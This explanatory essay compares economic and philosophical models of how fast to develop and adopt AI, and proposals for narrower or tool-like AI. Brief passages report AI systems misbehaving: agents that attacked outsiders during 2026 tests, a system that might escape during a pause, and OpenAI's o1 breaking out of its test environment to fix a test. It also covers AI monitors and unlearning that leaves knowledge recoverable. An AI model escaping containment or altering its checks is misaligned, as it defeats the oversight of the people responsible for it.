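In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption instead of limits on development. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI spreads slowly too, governments and companies will have time to become more resilient to failures by strengthening computer security, keeping people in charge of important systems, and investigating accidents.

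Narayanan and Kapoor also think that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because a small group of companies would hold most of the power and everyone else would be unprepared if the restrictions failed. Resilience helps even when nobody foresees the particular danger.

Adoption in 2026 supports them in some industries. In January, Anthropic found that people used Claude mainly for a limited set of tasks, especially coding, and that use varied a lot between countries. In a survey published by Anthropic, 57% of organisations said they used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% said they used them for processes involving several teams. Anthropic sells agents, so the survey is more likely to overstate adoption than understate it.

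Programming has changed much faster. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its products and systems. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. The change reached well beyond Anthropic. In 2025, programmers made about a billion changes to projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. By mid-2026, the site was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 average.

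Any plan that relies on slow adoption has a serious problem, because AI companies are among the fastest adopters and use AI to build more AI. Capability can speed up while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to buy an older model, and they may then face hackers who are using a newer one.

Slow adoption can also weaken resilience. In the first weeks of Anthropic's programme for repairing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, faster than organisations could fix them. A hospital that takes two years to adopt a new tool may be almost as slow to install a security patch.

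Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to fund faster repairs. Resilience would be worth funding even if every developer paused tomorrow, because people can already download capable models and a pause would not recall them. But defenders also need time to make the repairs. Anthropic gave them some by restricting access to Mythos Preview, and a delay in developing the next model would have given them more.

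## How long to wait: the economic models

A delay gives researchers and defenders more time, but it also postpones any benefits of the next system. Since 2023, several economists and a philosopher have built mathematical models of this trade-off, and their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades. Nobody knows the true values of most of the models' inputs, so the answers are not very useful as forecasts. The models are more useful for showing what someone must assume to favour a long or short wait.

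### A technology for every sector

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which many sectors, such as farming, banking and education, all use an old technology. A new technology arrives that every sector could use and that improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology can switch back, but others suffer the damage permanently. For example, schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

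Waiting brings information, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

The best policy for society is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage. A sector should adopt if its possible damage is below a threshold *L*, which satisfies this equation:

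(*L* − *a*) / (*r* − *gN*) = (*a* − e^(−*q*)) / (*m* × *k* × *h*) − e^(−*q*) / (*r* − *gO*)

- *a* is how much a sector produces per year for each unit of the new technology's quality. *L* and the sector's yearly damage are in the same units.
- *q* is the natural logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's, so e^(−*q*) is the old quality as a fraction of the new.
- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses lose weight.
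- *gN* and *gO* are the yearly rates at which the new and old technologies improve.
- *m* is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous.
- *k* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one (λ in the paper).
- *h* is the probability that a sector cannot switch back (η in the paper).

The rule weighs a gain now against a possible loss later. Suppose *a* is 1 and e^(−*q*) is 0.8, so that a sector produces 1 unit a year with the new technology and 0.8 with the old, and gains 0.2 a year by adopting the new one. If *m* is 0.1, *k* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.5, the chance that the disaster strikes in the coming year and leaves the sector stuck is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

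A stuck sector permanently loses the use of the old technology. A yearly sum that grows at rate *g* is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times its current size today, so if the old technology produces 0.8 a year, *r* is 0.05 and *gO* is 0.02, the sector loses 0.8/0.03, or 26.7 units. It also suffers any damage that exceeds what the new technology still produces. If the damage is 1.2 a year, the excess is 0.2. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, that excess adds a loss of 0.2/0.02, or 10 units. A 1 in 200 chance of losing 36.7 units is an expected loss of about 0.18, which is less than the gain of 0.2, so the sector should adopt the new technology.

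Now suppose the new technology improves by 4% a year and everything else stays the same. The excess damage is worth 0.2/0.01, or 20 units, and the average cost rises to 0.23, so the sector should wait.

For the whole economy, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.2/0.005 − 0.8/0.03, or 13.3. *L* is then 1 + 13.3 × (0.05 − *gN*), or 1.27 at 3% growth and 1.13 at 4%. If sectors' damages are spread evenly between 1 and 2, about 27% of sectors should adopt at 3% growth but only about 13% at 4%.

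### Why faster progress can argue for slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster, for two reasons. First, they assume the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since a better language model, for instance, can write better disinformation. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

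In the paper's example, *r* is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the adopting sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. By the equation, the first sectors should still adopt the faster technology earlier, after about 9 years compared with about 18 for the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. The case for slowing down therefore applies mostly to the later, more dangerous sectors.

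Private companies would not follow this schedule, because they bear only part of the damage. In the illustration with 3% growth, suppose a sector's total damage would be 1.6 but its companies would bear only 1.2. They would adopt, since 1.2 is below the threshold of 1.27, although society would be better off if they waited. A tax equal to the expected damage they don't bear would make them wait. Here it would be 0.005 × 0.4/0.02, or 0.1 a year. If the government couldn't set a separate tax for each sector, it could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk had fallen. Relins and Birks's proposed pause in police use is a rule of this kind.

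The result about growth holds only if damages are large. If a sector's damage is smaller than what it produces with the new technology, the technology is worth using in the long run even after a disaster, and faster growth is then a reason to adopt more of it. But when people are unsure how large the damage will be, any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

Generality matters less to the result than the model's set-up suggests. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their results would be the same if each sector faced its own separate disaster instead of one that struck the whole economy. The model adds up damage across sectors, so it makes no difference whether they fail together or separately. The model therefore supports caution about any technology whose damage is irreversible and grows with its power. The case for caution about generality itself needs another reason, such as the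 difficulty of helping every hospital in a region at once.

The model also covers only the adoption of a new technology, not the research behind it. It assumes the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so it gives no reason to train fewer or weaker AI models. It leaves out accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face incident. The model supports keeping AI out of some sectors for a while, which is much less than putting safety before capability would require.

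### When people learn only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. The economist Joshua Gans thinks much of the case for delay comes from this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms become known only when people use AI in the real world.

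Suppose, in a two-period example in the spirit of Gans's model, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period of use, and that there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. Using it then loses 0.05 per period on average (1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05), so people who could learn nothing would never adopt it.

Now suppose that using AI throughout the economy for one period reveals whether the damage is real. If people can then stop using it, they lose 0.05 on average in the first period but have a 65% chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second. Ignoring discounting, the average total gain is 0.60, so it is best to adopt AI everywhere immediately, despite the average loss in the first period.

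If people can't stop using AI, adopting it everywhere loses 0.05 twice. Trying it in about half the economy is better, with an average gain of about 0.10. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so using it in half gives people an even chance of finding out in time while keeping the other half safe.

A laboratory that could show in the first period whether AI is harmless, without anyone using it, would be better than either. People would wait, adopt AI only if it proved harmless, and gain 0.65 on average.

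| How people learn about the harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Adopt everywhere at once (0.60) | Try it in about half the economy (0.10) |
| In a perfect laboratory | Wait one period (0.65) | Wait one period (0.65) |

Gans's general results are similar. When people learn by doing and can reverse course, the chance to learn speeds up adoption. When they can't reverse course, the effect depends on what they would have done otherwise. Pessimists who would have rejected AI have a reason to try some of it, while optimists who would have adopted it everywhere have a reason to hold some of it back. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head", which is fair for the top left cell of the table but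 not for the other three.

People clearly learn both from laboratory tests and by doing. Gans writes that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials but poorly when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour after years of use. OpenAI's limited internal use of its model for long tasks was learning by doing, while the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are closer to laboratory tests.

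Gans's argument is convincing for the harms the paper is mainly about, such as job losses, misinformation and ordinary threats to computer security. It doesn't apply to irreversible catastrophes, because they would leave no second period in which to use what people had learned.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether a company can release an algorithm immediately or must first test it in a controlled setting. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the algorithm. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each developer really expects.

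*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing lines of research, either of which may prove harmful once people use it. It can be better to put more resources into the leading line, so that it becomes useful enough to outweigh its harm, than to fund both so that there is something to switch to. Making companies pay for harm afterwards also often works better than restricting them beforehand. These results apply to harms that one or two technical advances could outweigh. A company could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so the results are little help in deciding whether to risk it.

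### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how many years people should use AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% risk of killing everyone.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Economists estimate its value from what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death, and they put it at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that value is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. AI adds 10%, so using it for another year is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the gain from growth.

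How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money stops making life better. One common assumption is that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of about 33%. Another common assumption is that wellbeing has a ceiling. In one version (a "risk aversion" of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all under either assumption, because the risk is already as bad as losing 12% of a year's consumption.

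The ceiling on wellbeing also limits the value of enormous wealth. With Jones's numbers and a risk aversion of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest possible wellbeing, and ordinary economic growth would add much of the rest. Infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 7%.

The ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to between 25% and 30%. The case for taking a large risk therefore rests mostly on medical advances rather than higher incomes.

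In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI halves the death rate, people who give the future almost as much weight as the present would accept a risk of more than 90%, because everyone born later would also live longer.

This depends on the unlikely assumption in Jones's model that the death rate without AI stays at 1% a year forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually reduce the death rate as much as AI would, most future generations would live longer anyway, and rushing AI would help only the people who would otherwise die before then. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, an assumption Jones acknowledges many people would reject.

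Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting or spending more on safety could reduce the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds pauses to the model, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing and disease.

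Bostrom's first calculation is a simple comparison of life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, launching it increases average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

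Four assumptions make the figure so high:

- Superintelligence succeeds in stopping ageing, and everyone benefits. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.
- The thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the next one. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years about 18. The break-even risk falls to about 44%.
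- The only choices are to launch now or never.
- Only people who are already alive count.

The discount rate, which economists often choose by convention, makes a large difference. Bostrom also points out that life after superintelligence might be much better as well as longer, which would push the break-even risk back up.

### The timing model

Bostrom then drops the third assumption and lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. A simplified version of the model ignores the years that people live before the launch. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, as a life expectancy of 40 years implies, and that the risk of catastrophe falls continuously at a yearly rate *s*. When should the launch happen to give a person the best chance of reaching the long life that follows a successful one?

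Let the current risk be *p*. Waiting longer reduces the risk at a rate of *s* × *p* per year, but people who would have survived the launch die in the meantime at a rate of 0.025 × (1 − *p*) per year. Waiting is worthwhile while the first rate is larger. The two rates are equal when *p* = 0.025/(0.025 + *s*), so that is the risk at which to launch.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and *s* is 0.1, so it falls by about a tenth each year. At first, a year of waiting reduces the risk by 5 percentage points, but the possibility of dying before launch lowers a person's chance of reaching the long life by 1.25 points. After about 9 years, the risk has fallen to 20% and both effects are 2 points a year, so this is the best time to launch. Waiting until then raises that chance from 50% to about 64%.

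If *s* is 0.5, people should wait until the risk is below 5%, which takes only about 5 years because safety improves quickly. If *s* is 0.02, the launch threshold is 56%. The risk is already below that, so they should launch at once. Very slow safety progress is therefore a reason not to wait, since more people would die during the delay than the extra safety would save.

The full model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts the years before launch. If the risk starts at 50%, the optimal wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, and zero if it falls by only 1% a year. Adding a 3% discount rate to the 1% case raises the optimal wait to 29 years, but if life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the optimal wait returns to zero. The exact figures are unreliable because ordinary changes in the assumptions like these move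 the answer by decades.

A later version of the model has a more realistic account of how safety research progresses. Bostrom expects the research to go fastest just after developers have built an AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once the easiest problems are solved. In many cases, the best plan is then to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the best launch date depends on the results, and is sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

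This plan assumes that developers can safely build and keep a system they don't yet trust. If the system can escape during the pause, or if its makers can't tell that it has become dangerous, the greatest risk comes before the planned stop. The agents that attacked outsiders during tests in 2026 make this assumption a serious weakness.

Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, a pause that came too early could leave people unwilling to support another one when it would help. A pause might also never end, because the people in charge could have good reasons each time to delay the launch again. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

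### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most important objection is that the model leaves out future generations. Human extinction would prevent all of them from existing, but in the model it is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. Bostrom says the paper takes only the point of view of existing people and leaves the wider view for later work. He had taken that wider view in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

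In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that this separation is too convenient, because it lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion and then, if anyone objects, answer that it was only a calculation from one point of view. Philosophers often work out what a single view implies, and it can be useful. But "97%" is easy to quote without its assumptions, and Häggström is particularly worried that politicians and company leaders will use Bostrom's paper to justify going faster.

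Häggström's second objection is that the model leaves out most of what living people want. Many of them care about their grandchildren's children, or about whether humanity continues. Bostrom considers only people's concern for relatives and friends who are already alive, and concludes that it roughly cancels out, because the old want more time for the young and the young want faster cures for the old. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Without a survey, this is a guess, but it is probably closer to public opinion than 97%.

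**Consent** is a further problem for the comparison with surgery. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would affect eight billion people at once. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the "risk" in the model could equally stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Then a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the test, because it would raise the average from the current 40 years to 56 (4% of 1,400). Hardly anyone would accept such a launch. A person can reject it and still accept a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds, but would need some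 principle besides average life expectancy to explain the difference.

Delay still has a real downside. People who want to wait 20 years have to accept that some of those who die in the meantime might have lived if AI had come sooner, and the old and the sick have the most to lose. Bostrom's model makes this downside clearer than most arguments for a pause do.

### Which assumptions matter most

The simplified rule makes it possible to change one assumption at a time. The first row of the table is the case above, in which the risk starts at 50%, safety research reduces it at a rate of 0.1 a year, and 2.5% of people die each year. Each other row makes one change to that case.

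| Assumption | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20% | 9 years |
| The risk starts at 10% | 20% | None |
| The risk starts at 90% | 20% | 15 years |
| The risk falls at a rate of only 0.02 a year | 56% | None |
| Other medical advances halve the death rate | 11% | 15 years |
| Only very old people count, and 10% of them die each year | 50% | None |
| Humanity's survival is what counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 1% | 39 years |

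The last row makes the biggest difference. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that uses this rule for humanity as a whole. If only humanity's survival matters, the deaths of individuals during the wait no longer count against waiting, and the only danger is that something else destroys humanity first. The figure of 0.1% a year is only an illustration. Someone who thought that nuclear war or engineered diseases posed a much larger risk would want a shorter wait.

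People who agree about whose lives count can still disagree about how much safer AI would become if we waited. In the model, that depends on the rate *s*, which is higher when researchers can learn more without building or using stronger AI. Nobody has measured this rate well, and it probably differs between dangers.

The starting risk also matters, but less than you would expect from public arguments about it. Raising it from 50% to 90% adds only about 6 years to the wait, less than changing the goal from individual lives to humanity's survival does. Lowering it to 10% removes the case for waiting if only existing people count, but the wait under the rule is still about 23 years if the goal is humanity's survival.

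People could try to change what the fifth row depends on. In both Jones's and Bostrom's models, much of the loss from waiting comes from deaths that advanced AI might prevent. If less dangerous technology could prevent many of them first, even people who care only about those now alive would have a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

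## Whether narrow AI could deliver the benefits

People lose less from a delay in general-purpose AI if they can get the same benefits another way. For example, if narrow systems could supply 80% of the benefits of a new general-purpose model, people would go without only a fifth of them during a delay. Over five years, that loss would equal one year of the model's full benefits.

Nobody has measured what share of AI's benefits narrow AI could deliver. Several researchers and one very large company think the share is high, and they have proposed safer kinds of AI for developers to build instead. Some of these would be less general, some less autonomous, and some a little less of both.

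### Five proposals

Aguirre's proposal, "Tool AI", is the most permissive. Keep The Future Human would rule out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow a general-purpose system that is highly intelligent but only answers questions, or one that is no better than a human. People would have to make the important decisions. Anything a system did on its own would need a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as an estimated probability of failure, with reasons to believe the estimate. Developers can't yet give a well-supported estimate for a general-purpose agent, so this standard would probably exclude many agents already on sale.

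*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes many separate AI services in place of one superintelligent agent. One service might translate, another might design engines, and another might develop new services when people needed them. Each would have a limited task, but together they could eventually do almost anything. Drexler distinguishes the breadth of a task from the breadth of a system's knowledge, since a translation service does only one job but does it better if it has learned a lot about the world. The paper also accepts that such services could help criminals, or help someone build a dangerous agent.

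In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urges the industry to concentrate, at least for now, on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", mainly because he considers them more reliable. He cites an MIT study in which 95% of companies that had tried out AI saw little or no return, but the study covered earlier products, and models have improved a lot since. His proposal still leaves room for plenty of autonomy, since one of his good examples is Waymo, whose cars drive themselves.

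*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes Microsoft's plan to build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks such systems would be easier to contain and align. But the essay's first example is a companion that helps everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which is a very broad product. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes the company building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries, which would mean its narrow products were built on general-purpose models.

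*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is general-purpose but not autonomous. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses, and developers could use it to check an AI agent's actions before the agent took them.

| Proposal | Breadth | Autonomy |
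|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Allowed if people stay in control | Only with a guarantee |
| Drexler's services | Limited in each service, but not in the whole collection | Limited, though some services may be agents |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Kept | Given up |
| Marcus's specialised tools | Given up | Allowed |
| Microsoft's domain-specific systems | Partly given up | Partly given up |

### How Scientist AI would work

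Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the two usual steps in training a language model, imitating human text and earning rewards for answers people like, can each give it goals that nobody chose. They describe a different way to train the Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI.

Software would first relabel the training data to separate claims from facts. For example, it would turn a web page's claim that a drug is harmless into the statement that someone made that claim on a certain date. The Predictor would then estimate how likely the drug is to be harmless, given who said so and everything else in the data. A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off would likewise be evidence about what people write, so the Predictor would have no reason to imitate the robot. Training would reward the Predictor only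 for explaining the data well, not for what happened after someone used its answers.

Before releasing an answer, the system would compare the odds of harm with and without it. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it. The odds are then 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, so answering multiplies the odds by about ten. If the developers had allowed the odds to double at most, the system would withhold the answer.

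The Predictor might still be dishonest, but Bengio and colleagues prove that this is very unlikely under certain assumptions. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. For example, if it had an even chance of underestimating the danger in each of 20 questions, and its errors were independent, the chance of it doing so in all 20 would be about one in a million. Real errors would not be independent, because flaws in a neural network can spread from one subject to another. The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training pushes the errors in the same harmful direction.

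Another gap is that nobody has a finished method for relabelling the data. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is already researching such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). But LawZero first wants to build a guardrail for other companies' models, and would only "maybe" build a full alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

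Scientist AI is therefore a promising answer to the danger that an AI will pursue its own goals, but it does less to address the dangers that come from breadth. People could ask it about anything, so it would still be hard to test, and a malicious expert might still learn something useful from it.

### Proteins and weather

The best evidence that narrow AI could deliver the benefits comes from science. Biologists had spent decades trying to predict the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, because working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the positions of atoms along a protein's backbone with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins,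 and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Weather models have improved almost as much. In 2023 Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of weather records, with the main forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given altitude several days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while the conventional model needed a supercomputer. A year later, Price and colleagues reported that its successor, GenCast, which gives a range of possible outcomes, was more accurate than the Centre's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 measures.

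These systems still depend on older methods. GraphCast learned from weather records that scientists had reconstructed partly with a physics-based model, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory. Both tasks also suit narrow AI unusually well because each has a fixed question, decades of good data, and answers that researchers can check against a measured protein structure or the actual weather.

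### Mathematics and medicine

General-purpose models have done better in some other fields, most clearly in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. They scored 28 points out of 42. In 2025 a version of Gemini, a general-purpose model, scored 35. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session.

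In 2026 general-purpose models moved on to famous unsolved problems. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

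A pause in 2025 might have prevented or postponed these results, so delaying general-purpose AI has a downside. But mathematics may not need a general-purpose model. Software can check a formal proof step by step, which provides the clear measure of success that suits specialised training. However, nobody has built a specialised system that does as well as the general-purpose models.

In medicine, the evidence for narrow AI is weaker than it first appears. Suleyman's main example of a "domain specific" superintelligence is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses difficult cases from a medical journal. Sizov (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of simulated cases, compared with 36% for general doctors working alone with reference materials. The study did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases.

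MAI-DxO is a set of AI agents that question the patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. The agents run on general-purpose models from other companies. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from better underlying models. So Microsoft's success supports the case for narrow products, but it also shows how much they can gain from general-purpose AI.

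A pause wouldn't take those gains away, though. Hospitals could keep using a system built on GPT-5.5, and its makers could keep improving the rest of the system around the model. They would lose only the further improvement a stronger model would have brought.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stick with AI that only gives advice, because AI that acts is more useful and may also become more intelligent.

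The economic part of the argument is that human checks limit how much AI can speed up a process. If the checks take up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, and if they take up a tenth, it can increase the speed at most tenfold. As AI gets faster, companies therefore gain more by removing the person. The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", in which humans play with a program's help, people were once valuable partners. Branwen writes that from about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes just a wrong click.

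On intelligence, Branwen argues that learning involves choices. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Similarly, an AI that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also always act as a tool by giving an answer and taking no other action, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

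The economic prediction has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that users want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective can make it take more initiative. OpenAI's o1, for instance, broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working.

But the speed argument is much weaker for big decisions. If a company's board takes one day to approve a plan that an AI needs 99 days to carry out, removing the board saves only 1% of the time. Drexler likewise argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of disaster can slow the move to agents.

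The argument about intelligence may not hold in every case either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think that a system could use probabilities to choose good experiments without being an agent, although nobody has yet shown this with a system as capable as the best agents. Even if agents are always more capable, that may not justify the added risk.

Branwen's objection is about autonomy, so it counts most against Scientist AI and the more passive kinds of Tool AI. It hardly affects Marcus's proposal, because a specialised tool can also act autonomously. A driverless car, for example, takes passengers where they want to go without their having to drive, and it can do little else.

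### One model or many

Another commercial problem with Marcus's proposal is the cost of building a separate system for every task. Suppose a general-purpose model costs $1 billion to train and $100,000 to adapt to each task, while each narrow system costs $5 million. Narrow systems would then be cheaper only up to about 200 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, they would cost $5 billion and the general-purpose model $1.1 billion.

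Narrow AI compares even less favorably once the general-purpose model exists, because a company with a new task can then spend $100,000 to use that model or $5 million to build a narrow one. When the developer improves the general-purpose model, many of its uses may improve too.

Narrow systems can offset some of this advantage. They are often small and cheap to run, which matters for a task repeated millions of times. They are also easier to test, so a hospital that had to prove its software safe might find the narrow system cheaper overall. At present, companies often don't pay for the full harm their products might do, so market prices favour general-purpose models more than they should.

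### How to make a strong narrow model

A developer can train a narrow model from scratch, and AlphaFold shows how well this can work. But in *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a case in which training a narrow model from scratch fails. They gave small neural networks strings that included 64 data digits, each 0 or 1. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to say whether the number of 1s in a different set of four positions was odd or even. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those positions together.

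None of the 40 networks that practised only the hard task learned it within two billion examples. Of the 40 networks that also practised the easy tasks, 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples.

The hard task is so difficult because a partly correct method does no better than chance, even if it uses 15 of the 16 positions. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the easy tasks only needs to combine their four answers to solve the hard one.

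Michaud and colleagues call this task "fairly contrived" and point out that driverless cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. But something similar may help explain why models with broad knowledge are so good at programming and mathematics.

Developers can also start with a general-purpose model and keep only the useful part. They can do this by distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one, or by pruning, in which they delete parts of the large network and retrain the rest. Michaud and colleagues found that pruning needed less data than distillation or training from scratch to produce a small model that predicts Python code.

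However, Michaud and colleagues could not find a separate part of the network for Python. After retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. They also did not test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills. In the experiments with digits, networks pruned to keep one skill often retained some of another. They solved this by first training the networks with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted skill needed them, but they have not shown that this removes unwanted skills from a language model.

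Developers can also try to make a finished model forget particular knowledge, which researchers call **unlearning**. But the knowledge often remains in the model, which has only stopped using it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models after unlearning on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on other targeted facts that the retraining had not included. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a partial remedy, which is to train a fresh network to copy a model after unlearning. The knowledge is then much harder to bring back.

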